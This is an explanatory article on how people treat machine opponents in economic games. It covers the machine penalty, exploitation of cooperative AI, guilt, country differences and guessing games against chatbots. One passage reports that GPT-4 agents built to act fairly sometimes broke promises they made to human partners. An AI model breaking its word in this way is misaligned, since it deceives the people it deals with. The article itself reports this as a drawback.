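# How opponents adapt once they know they are facing a machine agent

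## What it means to know that an opponent is a machine

A machine agent is a program that chooses moves in a game, a market or a negotiation. Some follow one fixed rule, like a trading program that sells whenever a price drops below a set level. Others are language models that haggle in ordinary English. People, firms and institutions often act differently once they learn that the other side is a machine. They may offer it less than they would offer a person, expect different moves from it, probe it for habits, leave it out of deals, or change the rules so that it has to identify itself or stay away.

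Opponents change their behaviour partly because they learn they are facing a machine and partly because of how the machine plays. These causes are easy to confuse because a program usually differs from a person in both label and play. The label effect is the change in an opponent's behaviour that comes from learning that it faces a machine, while the machine's own behaviour stays the same. When the label makes opponents less cooperative or generous, the machine's resulting loss is the machine penalty.

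Economists mostly used computer opponents to study how one person decides without the noise that a second person adds. In *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, March (2019) reviewed 90 such experiments from more than five decades, few of which were designed to study machines. Board game champions had a more practical interest because they had to prepare for matches against machines. Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, began the third game of his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue with a quiet pawn move that grandmasters rarely play, to take the program out of its stored openings.

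### Three things an opponent may know

An opponent may know that the other side is a machine, which program it is, or what rule it follows. Someone who knows only that it is a machine must rely on general ideas about machines, such as that they calculate well, don't take offence, and leave nobody poorer when they lose. Someone who knows which program it is can study its past play and sometimes practise against a copy. Someone who knows the rule can work out the best reply, and it then hardly matters whether a person or a program is following the rule.

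Someone can have one of these pieces of knowledge without another. A trader can infer the rule behind a stream of orders without knowing whether a human placed them. People facing a language model often know its name but cannot write down the rule it follows.

In the laboratory, the experimenter usually tells people that their opponent is a machine. Most of the studies that March reviewed also explained the computer's behaviour in detail. Others gave a hint, for instance that the computer would "make as much money as possible for itself", and some mentioned only that a computer was playing. Outside the laboratory, when people are told that a participant is a machine, they tend to be told nothing more about it.

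Players also notice regularities for themselves. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had people play a market game against learning algorithms and told them only that they faced a computer. Pilot participants guessed the deterministic rules too easily, so the researchers added random noise to the programs' choices. A player who can't see a pattern can test for one by making an odd move and watching the response. The odd move is seldom the most profitable one, so testing is worthwhile mainly in long encounters.

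Suspicion alone can change behaviour in some settings. An experiment by Farjam and Kirchkamp, included in March's review, compared two artificial asset markets in which every trader was human. Traders in the first market knew this, while those in the second thought that programs might be trading among them. Price bubbles were smaller in the second market. Petrova (2026) describes a different result in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, which reports on work by Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2024). In that work, people became less fair and less trusting when they knew that an AI was deciding for the other side, but behaved normally when they were unsure.

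### Best responses and exploitation

A game, in the economist's sense, is any situation in which each party's earnings depend on the others' choices as well as its own. A strategy is a plan for choosing moves that may include chance. In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player wins £1 from the second; if they differ, she pays the second £1.

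Suppose the second player is a program that shows heads 60% of the time. The first player's best response, the move that pays her most given what the opponent does, is heads every time. Over 100 rounds she can expect to win 60 and lose 40, which puts her £20 ahead. This is exploitation: gaining at an opponent's expense from a regularity in how it plays. Had the program shown heads and tails equally often, no strategy of hers would have earned more than zero on average. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and such a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. (Exploitability, a measure that researchers apply to game programs, puts a figure on the loss; for the 60% program it is 20p a round.)

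A player who exploits a program can become predictable herself. If she plays heads every time, a program that learns will switch to tails. Even so, March concludes that, given a hundred rounds or more, people with very little information learn to exploit both fixed errors and fairly sophisticated learning algorithms.

An exploitable regularity need not be an error, either. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation* (Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues, 2024), two cooperators earn 90 points each and two defectors earn 40 each, while a player who defects on a cooperator earns 120 and leaves the other with nothing. In a single round, defection earns more whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. If the rounds continue, cooperation can also be an equilibrium, because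 a player who defects now may lose the other's cooperation later. But against a program that always cooperates, anyone can earn 120 points by defecting.

### Why someone might offer a machine less

In the ultimatum game, a proposer receives a sum, say £10, and offers part of it to a responder. Both keep their shares if the responder accepts, and get nothing otherwise. A responder who cared only about money would accept a penny, but people often refuse offers they consider unfair, and proposers offer about 40% of the sum on average.

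Two quite different kinds of proposer could offer £4 to a person and £1 to a machine.

Alice cares only about her own money. She thinks people always accept £4 but accept £1 only three times in ten. Offering a person £4 would therefore earn her a certain £6, while offering £1 would earn her 0.3 × £9 = £2.70 on average. She assumes a machine will accept anything, so offering it £1 would earn her £9. Only her beliefs about the responder differ between the two cases.

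Ben expects people and machines alike to accept £4 every time and £1 seven times in ten. Offering £1 would therefore earn him 0.7 × £9 = £6.30 on average, slightly more than the £6 he is sure to keep by offering £4. If he cared only about his own money, he would offer everyone £1. He offers the person £4 because he cares what the person gets, but he doesn't care what the machine gets, so he offers it £1.

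The dictator game distinguishes Alice from Ben. It works like the ultimatum game, except that the recipient cannot refuse. Alice gives nothing to anyone because she no longer has to worry about refusal. Ben still gives something to the person and nothing to the machine. A gap between human and machine recipients in the dictator game therefore points to changed concern, and a gap that appears only in the ultimatum game points to changed beliefs. Researchers also use this pair of games as a general test of strategic thinking. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten language models as proposers, and only five offered more when the other side could refuse.

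de Kleijn, van Es and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphization of artificial agents leads to fair and strategic, but not altruistic*, ran both games with 136 students, mostly women, each seated opposite a person, a humanoid robot, a spider-like robot or a laptop. Ultimatum offers did not differ detectably between the four. Dictator gifts did: the person received 45% of the money on average and the humanoid robot 34%. This is Ben's pattern more than Alice's, with fear of refusal holding up the ultimatum offers to machines. It is thin evidence, though. Each group had only about 30 people, everyone played the dictator game just once, and the human recipient was sitting across the table. Dev, de Kleijn and Mukherjee (2026), in *Dictator game decisions with robot recipients*, cite two meta-analyses that put the usual gift to a person at 28–30%, so 45% is high.

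What people give in a dictator game reflects social norms and a wish to look decent to the experimenter, as well as concern for the recipient. When the recipient is a machine, giving can also depend on who gets the money. von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, varied this in an online experiment that combined a dictator game with a game of reciprocity. Participants chose to share 29.9% of the time with a person, about 24% with a machine whose earnings went to a person, 13% when the machine kept the money, and 9% when nobody received it. Participants who were told nothing about where the money went shared 14.5% of the time, close to the rates when no human stood to gain. The researchers also checked the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not say who received the machine's earnings. Much of the apparent indifference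 to machines may therefore come from a belief that no person stands to gain. Concern for the agent itself also seems to play some part, since Lee, Lucas and Gratch, in *Comparing Mind Perception in Strategic Exchanges*, found that people gave more to artificial agents described as capable of emotion.

Asking people what they expect is another way to separate beliefs from concern. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) did this across nine experiments in *Algorithm exploitation*. Participants expected an AI partner to cooperate about as much as a human one, but they cooperated less with the AI. This is probably because they had less concern for the AI, since their expectations were similar for both.

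The label's effect on responders in the ultimatum game is harder to interpret. Responders move last and have nothing to predict, so any effect must come from how the offer feels, and the findings conflict. de Kleijn and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people refused unfair offers less often when a computer had made them. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) cites two 2025 experiments in which responders were harder on an AI's offers than on a person's. Perhaps the reaction depends on whether there is anybody to blame. In one of the older experiments, the computer generated its unfair offers at random, whereas a low offer from a language model can look like an attempt to take advantage, on its own behalf or its user's.

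Economists had already separated the two causes, belief and concern, in experiments that used machines mainly as controls. In one asset market that March describes, mispricing fell by half when a single human traded with programs and knew that they followed the equilibrium strategy. Uncertainty about the other traders, which is a matter of belief, had therefore contributed to the bubble. In public-goods games, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, people contribute about half as much when the other members are computers that collect no money. Concern for the other players accounts for roughly the half that disappears, and the researchers attributed the remaining contributions to confusion about the game.

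### What each kind of experiment can show

The most natural experiment pairs people with a real machine and tells them so. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew every time whether it was a person or a language-model agent. They cooperated as much with agents built to act fairly as with people, and less with agents built to be selfish or always cooperative. This comparison is what a firm needs if it is about to deploy an agent that is identified as a machine. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the agents also behaved differently from people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020) faced the same problem. People had cooperated less with a robot than with one another, but the partner's visible identity, the chance to talk and the partner's strategy had all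 differed. The researchers had to run a further study in which the algorithm played disguised as a human.

To isolate the effect of the label, a comparison must keep the behaviour the same and change only the name. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, did this by putting machine labels on human players. All 2,234 participants were people, and in mixed groups those who appeared to the others as "AI" earned about 18% less. The researchers note that the design does not show whether the others expected an AI to bargain differently or thought it deserved less.

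In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had participants play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted program that they believed to be either a bot or a person. The bot label cut the odds of cooperating to about a third (an odds ratio of 0.35), which would take someone who cooperates half the time down to about a quarter. The scripts were the same under both labels, but the program's moves could still differ. One script was tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's last move, so a participant who defected early on the "bot" soon faced a less cooperative partner than one who didn't. First moves give the cleanest measure of the label's effect because the program has not yet reacted to the participant.

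This design needs deception, which experimental economists avoid; March left such studies out of his review. Blonski and colleagues found a truthful alternative. Some of their 1,847 participants played other people. Others played an algorithm that copied the recorded choices of those people, or one trained to maximise its own profit, and everyone knew which kind of opponent they had. After each round the game continued with a fixed probability. Theory predicted no cooperation at the two lower probabilities and full cooperation at the highest. Participants cooperated in the first round of a game this often:

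| Opponent | Game likely to end soon (40% or 55% chance of another round) | Game likely to go on (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 47% | 77% |
| Algorithm copying people | 28% | 65% |
| Profit-maximising algorithm | 9% | 57% |

The difference between the first and second rows is the label effect, or close to it. The difference between the second and third rows mixes the effect of the algorithm's behaviour with that of what participants had heard about its aim. Much of this second difference came from experience. In their first game, more than half of the participants cooperated, whichever opponent they faced. The profit-maximiser never opened with cooperation in the short games, and participants' rate of cooperation with it dropped sharply by the second game. In the long games, the same algorithm always opened with cooperation, but people still cooperated with it less than with one another.

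A partner's label and conduct can also have opposite effects. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that an AI created a greater sense of closeness in online conversation than people did, but only when it was labelled as human. A test that used only true labels would have missed this advantage. For the same reason, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, included only studies whose human and machine partners performed alike.

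Many experiments have no human comparison. Of the 90 that March reviewed, 36 never compared play against computers with play without them, and a champion's match against a chess program is a similar test. Such tests can show how much people win against a particular rule once they have had time to study it, as the market game of Dürsch and colleagues did for five learning algorithms. They cannot show whether people would have treated a person who played the same way differently.

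## Less guilt and less generosity towards machines

Karpus and colleagues found that participants expected as much cooperation from an AI as from a person but cooperated less with the AI in return. They called this pattern "algorithm exploitation" and designed their nine experiments to distinguish it from mistrust.

### How people repay a cooperative machine

The researchers recruited 1,975 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each person played one game, once, for up to $2 on top of a 50-cent fee, and knew whether the partner was a human or an AI. The AI cooperated at the same rate as people had in the same role, so if 74% of them had cooperated, it cooperated with a probability of 74%. Both kinds of partner therefore behaved alike on average, and any difference in how participants treated them came from knowing which kind they faced.

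The trust game produced the largest difference. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or leave the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for herself with nothing for her partner. She doesn't have to predict her partner's choice, because her partner has already trusted her. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when their partner was human, compared with 34% when their partner was an AI.

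Other participants played one of three games in which both players choose at the same time: the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt. Chicken resembles the prisoner's dilemma, except that mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, so a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 100 points each, a defector earns 50 whatever the other player does, and a lone cooperator earns nothing. Karpus and colleagues also asked everyone what they expected their partner to do.

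| Game and role | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

None of the differences in expectation was statistically significant. Mistrust also doesn't explain why participants who expected their partner to cooperate were less likely to cooperate with an AI than with a person. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of these participants cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. In Chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

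Cooperation with AIs fell only where defecting earned a player more. A first player in the trust game who expects her partner to cooperate earns more by cooperating too, and first players treated people and AIs alike. The Stag Hunt tested whether people simply want to beat machines. A player who defects on a cooperator in this game finishes 50 points ahead of her partner but earns 50 points less than she would by cooperating. Someone determined to beat her partner would still defect, but few participants did so against either a person or an AI. Among those who expected cooperation, 98% cooperated with a person and 91% with an AI. The researchers attributed this small gap to participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI.

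The evidence is much stronger for the trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for a difference in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the overall results for the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken would have narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold, while the result for second players in the trust game would pass any common test. Four replications with 636 new participants followed the same pattern. People again exploited the AI in the trust game, but the effect in Chicken was weaker. The researchers thought exploitation had diminished somewhat and that the pandemic, then under way, had made people more cautious and cooperative in general.

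The replications also changed the description of the AI. The original participants read that its developers were making it sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. Half of the new participants read nothing about how it reasoned, and the other half also read that its earnings would go to the institution it represented. Second players in the trust game still took advantage of it under both descriptions.

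A second player in the trust game may feel that she owes her partner nothing, because the partner may have cooperated out of self-interest, hoping for 70 points instead of 30. The ninth experiment used a new game, Reciprocity, to remove this excuse. The first player can stop or continue. If the first player continues, the second player can either stop or hand the final decision back to the first player, who then splits the money equally, at $1 each, or takes $2 and leaves the second player nothing. Handing the decision back is an act of kindness, because it exposes the second player to a loss and cannot earn them more than stopping would.

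Most participants continued at the start, 86% with a human partner and 91% with an AI, which made sense only if they expected their partner to be kind. When the partner was kind, 43% of those facing a person split the money, compared with 22% of those facing an AI. Most participants who had relied on the AI's kindness therefore did not return it. Only about 50 people in each group reached this last decision, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

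### What guilt explains

After each game, participants rated their feelings about the outcome, including guilt, from 0 ("not at all") to 6 ("very"). The difference was clearest in Reciprocity, where people who had kept all the money felt less guilty if their partner was an AI. *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2016) had already reported less guilt towards machines.

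*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) gives average guilt ratings for the Americans in the earlier study who had exploited a cooperative partner in the trust game or the prisoner's dilemma. The ratings averaged 1.5 out of 6 when the partner was a person and 0.7 when it was an AI, so even people who exploited another human mostly reported little guilt.

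These averages probably understate the difference because they leave out everyone who cooperated. People who would have felt terrible about cheating a human probably split the money instead, so they never rated their guilt about cheating. In the trust game, only a quarter of second players took everything from a human partner, while two-thirds took everything from an AI, so those who exploited humans were perhaps less prone to guilt.

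The experiments show that less guilt and more exploitation occur together, but not that one causes the other. Participants rated their guilt after they had acted and seen the result, but only the guilt they expected to feel could have affected their decision. People may also play down their guilt afterwards to justify what they did. Showing causation would require an experiment that changed guilt directly.

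Karpus and colleagues considered several other explanations. People might dislike unequal outcomes between humans but not between a human and a machine. They might treat machines as outsiders, but research finds that people cooperate less with outsiders because they expect less cooperation in return, and participants expected at least as much cooperation from the AI as from humans. Or people might cooperate to match a sacrifice. A person who cooperates seems to have weighed her own interest against a shared one and given something up. If people think a machine merely pursues the goal its designers set, they see no sacrifice to match.

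The reasons participants wrote down partly fit this picture. They more often gave selfish reasons for cooperating with an AI, and more often mentioned mutual benefit when they cooperated with a person. People can therefore cooperate with AIs and with other people at the same rate but for different reasons. A first player who trusts an AI because trusting benefits them may stop as soon as the benefit disappears.

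### The average across many experiments

One research group's games might not be typical. The meta-analysis by Zhou and colleagues combines 146 studies that compared how people react to human and machine partners that perform equally well. The researchers drew 468 effect sizes from these studies and sorted them into 23 kinds of response.

Hedges' *g* expresses each difference as the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary, with a correction for small samples. Here, a negative *g* means a weaker response towards machines than towards people. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If people give other people 30% of a sum on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a *g* of −0.65 means they give machines 17% on average.

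| Response | *g* | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| Moral engagement | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| Behavioural trust | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |
| Strategic economic behaviour | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |

Prosocial behaviour means voluntary acts that benefit the partner, such as sharing money in a dictator game. Moral engagement covers moral acts, intentions and feelings such as guilt. Both fall when the partner is a machine, and the results varied little between studies. However, only nine of the 146 studies measured prosocial behaviour and only eight measured moral engagement, so the evidence for each is thinner than the total suggests.

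Zhou and colleagues found strong statistical support for no difference in behavioural trust between machine and human partners. A person shows behavioural trust by taking a risk in the expectation that the partner will behave well, as the first player in the trust game does. People are therefore about as ready to rely on a machine as on a person of equal ability, and their lower generosity towards machines does not come from a general reluctance to deal with them.

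Strategic economic behaviour covers choices in games where each player has to anticipate the other. The confidence interval includes zero, and even its lower end is a small effect. The average can be this small even though the label cut second players' cooperation by more than half in the trust game, because it covers many games and roles, including decisions in which cooperating serves the player's own interest. Karpus and colleagues found hardly any difference in those decisions either. The studies of strategic behaviour also varied only moderately around their average, so it probably doesn't hide many large effects in opposite directions. Together, the figures support the fairly narrow claim that people are less generous to machines when generosity costs them something and they have little to gain from it.

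These figures all describe an earlier generation of machines. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, before most experiments with language-model agents had appeared, and none of the generative-AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the machines in the review followed fixed rules, used older learning methods or had a hidden human operator. The typical study also involved a single encounter between two parties, so its results don't show what happens in groups, such as the three-player bargaining studied by Godazgar and colleagues, where people labelled as AI earned less.

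### Differences between countries

Most early experiments took place in Western countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues repeated the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan, using translated instructions and similar payments, and compared the results with the American data. They expected Japanese participants to exploit the AI too, though perhaps less.

In Japan, 66% of second players in the trust game repaid a human partner and 56% repaid an AI. The drop of 10 percentage points was not statistically significant and was far smaller than the 41-point drop among Americans. In the prisoner's dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated 41% of the time with a person and 42% with an AI, compared with 49% and 36% in the United States.

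The data do not fully support the researchers' conclusion that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan. They combined the second players in the trust game with the participants in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation. Of these, 69% cooperated with a person and 61% with an AI. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. There is better evidence that the gap between cooperation with people and with AI is smaller in Japan, though it comes mainly from the trust game. Among participants in the prisoner's dilemma who expected cooperation, the difference between the countries was not significant.

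Japanese participants who had exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it, rating their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, against 0.7 for the Americans. They were angrier, more disappointed and less happy about it than the Americans were, and they felt similarly guilty about exploiting an AI and a person. In one survey that the researchers cite, more people in Japan than in the United States thought that robots can have emotions, which might explain the difference. Japanese participants may also have worried more about their reputation, or pictured a human who would benefit from the AI's earnings. The study did not test these explanations, and two countries can differ in many ways besides their attitudes to machines.

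The contrast is probably not between East Asia and the West. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite research in which people in China considered mistreating an automated vehicle more acceptable than mistreating one with a human driver. In an experiment described below, Chinese students also cooperated less with some language-model agents than with one another.

### Machines that act for people

When a machine's earnings benefit nobody, treating it badly harms no one, so "exploitation" may be the wrong word. But most machine agents outside the laboratory act for a person or a firm. If people treat machines worse than humans only because no human benefits, the difference should disappear in these cases.

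The gap in generosity between humans and machines seems to shrink without disappearing when a person benefits from the machine's earnings, as it did in the sharing experiment by von Schenk and colleagues. In the trust game of Karpus and colleagues, participants exploited the AI even when its earnings went to an institution. However, an institution is a rather remote beneficiary, and the researchers note that harming one is different from harming a particular person.

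Dvorak and colleagues had the language model make decisions on behalf of another human, which comes closer to everyday use (described in PsyPost, 2026). The person it represented therefore bore the loss of fairness and trust. Someone who sends an agent to deal with others may bear part of the machine penalty, at least when the others know that the agent is deciding.

The guilt explanation fits this result less well than it fits the earlier experiments. A person still loses if the other side behaves selfishly, so concern for that person should have prevented the change. Perhaps the machine makes its user seem more distant, or perhaps people think that someone who hands over a decision deserves less consideration. Expectations may matter too, since a participant can hardly know how a language model will decide for somebody else. Dvorak and colleagues' main comparison does not separate these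 possibilities.

### Why unconditional cooperation does not remove the penalty

If people hold back because they fear selfishness, an agent that always cooperates should win them over. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) allows a direct check. This experiment, mentioned earlier, studied fair, selfish and cooperative agents with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities.

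In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 70 points each and two defectors 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Before choosing, each partner sent two short messages. The agents ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and differed only in the character their instructions described. The selfish agent cared only about its own points, while the cooperative agent also wanted its partner to do well. The fair agent valued both sides' interests but gave its own somewhat more weight. The instructions did not specify when any agent should cooperate.

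Participants who knew what they were facing cooperated only 0.11 standard deviations less with the fair agents than with people, a difference that was not statistically significant. They cooperated 0.52 standard deviations less with the cooperative agents and 0.97 less with the selfish agents. The cooperative agents' altruism roughly halved the shortfall compared with selfishness, but it did not bring cooperation up to the human level, even though these agents kept every promise they made.

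Greed alone cannot explain why people treated the fair agents better. A player who cared only about her own points would have defected against every agent, since defecting earns an extra 10 points against a partner who cooperates and an extra 30 against one who defects. The result is more puzzling because the fair agents sometimes defected. On average, participants therefore gave up more points by cooperating with them than by cooperating with the agents that always cooperated.

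Participants rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, and as more capable of acting and taking responsibility, yet they took advantage of the agents more. In human pairs, people who found their partners trustworthy tended to cooperate more, but with agents, the partner's perceived intelligence predicted cooperation much better than its perceived trustworthiness did.

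Guilt doesn't fully explain the pattern either. Participants rated all three kinds of agent as less able to feel than a person. If people find it easy to exploit machines because machines cannot suffer, the fair agents should have faced the same penalty as the cooperative ones. Wang and colleagues instead point to strong reciprocity, a readiness to cooperate, and to stop when others don't. Human players often behave this way. The fair agents usually agreed to cooperate and usually kept their word. Expert raters who read the agents' reasoning attributed most of the broken agreements to fear of being cheated or dislike of an unequal result.

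The idea of sacrifice may connect this experiment with the one by Karpus and colleagues. An agent that always cooperates may appear to give nothing up, because it never seems to consider defecting. If it sometimes defected, it would show that it could have done so this time too, and its cooperation would look more like a choice worth reciprocating. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

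After ten rounds of play, Wang and colleagues paid students a bonus for correctly estimating how often others in the same condition had cooperated. Students who had played fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played people. Students who had played cooperative agents were split over whether others would return the favour or exploit it. These estimates predicted a student's own cooperation better than anything else in the survey. But people often assume that others act as they do, so the estimates may partly reflect what each student had already done.

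The role of broken promises is just as uncertain. Across all the agents, participants cooperated most with those that broke a few promises and less with those that broke none or many. But the agents that broke none were mainly the cooperative ones, and those that broke many were mainly the selfish ones. The pattern may only reflect the fact that the fair agents did best. The fair agents also reached agreements with participants more often than the other agents, and they may have negotiated differently. To learn whether occasional defection itself helps, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the messages the same.

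It is also unclear how much of the shortfall depends on the machine label. In a second version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues told students only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans". Again, fair agents matched people, and cooperative and selfish agents did not. Some students may have guessed correctly from the messages, but people don't seem to need a definite label to take advantage of a partner that always cooperates. They might do the same to a human who always cooperated, but the experiment had no such group for comparison. By contrast, Karpus and colleagues' AI copied human behaviour and still received less, so its penalty came from the label.

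An agent's goodwill can become a weakness once others can count on it. Karpus and colleagues warned in 2021 that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and legislators advertise it as benevolent by default. Wang and colleagues' fair agents may be a remedy, but the evidence comes from students playing for small sums, and the agents' readiness to break promises would be a serious drawback in a negotiator or an assistant.

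When an agent meets the same party again, it can make its cooperation depend on what that party did last time, without breaking its word. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, found high cooperation with a chatbot in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with conversation. But repetition is not always enough. Blonski and colleagues' participants cooperated less with algorithms than with people even in long games. Other participants can also provide rewards and punishments. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, studied nearly 2,000 people in a repeated public-goods game, some of whom believed that their partners were machines. Letting players either reward or punish one another raised cooperation with the supposed machines, but it reached the level seen with human partners only when players could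 do both.

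## What opponents expect a machine to do

Participants in Karpus and colleagues' games expected an AI to cooperate about as often as a person, so mistrust could not explain why they exploited it. In other games, people do seem to expect different play when told their opponent is a machine. Someone who thinks a machine calculates better than a person will predict different moves from it, so her own best response changes too, even if she cares only about her own money.

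### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average of the numbers picked wins the prize.

If a large crowd picks at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is two-thirds of that, or about 33. But if everyone else works this out and guesses 33, the best guess becomes 22. Another step leads to 15, the next to 10, and so on towards zero. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps a player takes. A player who guesses 33 has taken one step, and a player who guesses 22 has taken two.

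Ruling out bad guesses also leads to zero. The average can't exceed 100, so the target, which is two-thirds of the average, can't exceed 67, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher. If nobody does, the target can't exceed 44. If everyone sees this too, it can't exceed 30, and the limit keeps falling until only zero is left. Everyone guessing zero is therefore the Nash equilibrium.

Zero is usually a bad guess against people because most of them stop after one or two steps of reasoning. If the average guess is 30, the target is 20, and a player who reasons all the way to zero will lose to someone who guessed 19. A player's guess therefore depends both on how far she can reason and on how far she expects the others to, and she should guess lower the more steps she expects them to take.

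### People against chatbots

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) tested whether people guess lower against language models than against other people. In April 2024, 72 students from outside the economics department played a guessing game in groups of three for a £3 prize, which tied winners shared. Each student played first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as advanced chatbots. Nobody learned any results until the end.

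The average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the chatbots. Half of the students guessed lower against the chatbots, by 18 points on average, while 38% guessed higher, by about 7. Much of the fall came from students who chose the equilibrium guess of zero, which 3 of the 72 did against people and 11 did against the chatbots. Without the zeros, the average was 30.5 against people and 27.2 against the chatbots.

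The researchers also identified the students who reasoned best, using a two-player version of the game. With two players, the lower number always wins because it is closer to two-thirds of the average. Zero therefore can never lose, yet only 16 students chose it at least once in two attempts. To count as strong reasoners, students also had to respond correctly when they knew the other players' numbers and act in line with their own predictions. About a third of the strong reasoners guessed zero against the chatbots, compared with about a tenth of the other students. The paper gives the number of strong reasoners as 12 in one place and 17 in another, and the difference between the two groups' guesses narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance, so the result is suggestive at best.

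When asked why, six of the 11 students who guessed zero said the chatbots would be able to reason their way to zero. Four said the chatbots would cooperate so that everyone could choose zero and share the prize, a reason the researchers had not expected. The three players would tie if they all chose the same number, but zero is the only number that nobody would be tempted to undercut.

The order of the tasks weakens the evidence. Every student faced people first and chatbots later, so some may have guessed lower because they had thought about the game for longer. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was the first task. Without that session, the average difference shrinks to 4 points and is no longer statistically significant, and the rise in zeros becomes marginal. Reversing the order for half of the students would have shown whether order explained the difference. Still,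 the lower guesses against chatbots fit other research on opponents' reputations. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an experiment by Agranov and colleagues in which people guessed lower against graduate students than against undergraduates, and the word "chatbot" may have a similar effect to "graduate student".

### A wrong belief that cost nothing

The students who expected the chatbots to choose zero were wrong. Barak and Costa-Gomes had already had GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 play the game, and both chose 50, the number where the chain of reasoning starts. Claude described 50 as a balance between guessing too high and too low. GPT-3.5 confused the game with the "centipede game".

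The mistake did not reduce anyone's earnings. If a student guesses zero and both chatbots guess 50, the average is 33 and the target is 22. Zero is 22 away from the target and 50 is 28 away, so the student wins the full £3. Any other guess below 50 also wins the full amount. A student who had stuck with 29, the average guess against people, would have won just as much. Guessing lower helped only those who would otherwise have guessed 50 or more.

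Zero could still have lost against other guesses. If one chatbot had chosen 20 and the other 50, the target would have been about 16, and the chatbot that chose 20 would have won. In a group of three, zero wins outright only if the higher of the other two guesses is less than 1.25 times the lower. The students who chose zero were lucky that the chatbots agreed with each other. If the students had been right about the chatbots, zero would have earned £1 and any other guess would have earned nothing.

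People don't always adjust to machine opponents. For *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides a fixed budget between contests. In their version, two candidates each spread 100 campaign trips over nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match. The first tournament included only people's plans, the second added some from language models, and in the third, half the plans came from models. Just over 200 people entered each tournament, and they could submit a different plan each time.

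People hardly changed their plans from one tournament to the next. The most popular approach, which concentrates on five states, accounted for 55% of people's plans in the first tournament, 50% in the second and 48% in the third. Dagaev and colleagues conclude that people worked from the rules of the game and treated the models much like human competitors. The incentives may also have been too weak to make anyone reconsider, since most of the prizes were signed popular-science books.

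The games may explain part of the contrast. In the guessing game, a player who believes that machines reason further has a reason to choose a lower number. In Colonel Blotto, the same belief doesn't help her choose a plan, because every plan loses to some other plan and she would need to know which ones the models tend to use. The models' plans were in fact rather crude. In the third tournament, 27% of them split the trips almost evenly, compared with 7% of people's plans, and people took all of the top ten places.

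### Repeated games with conversation

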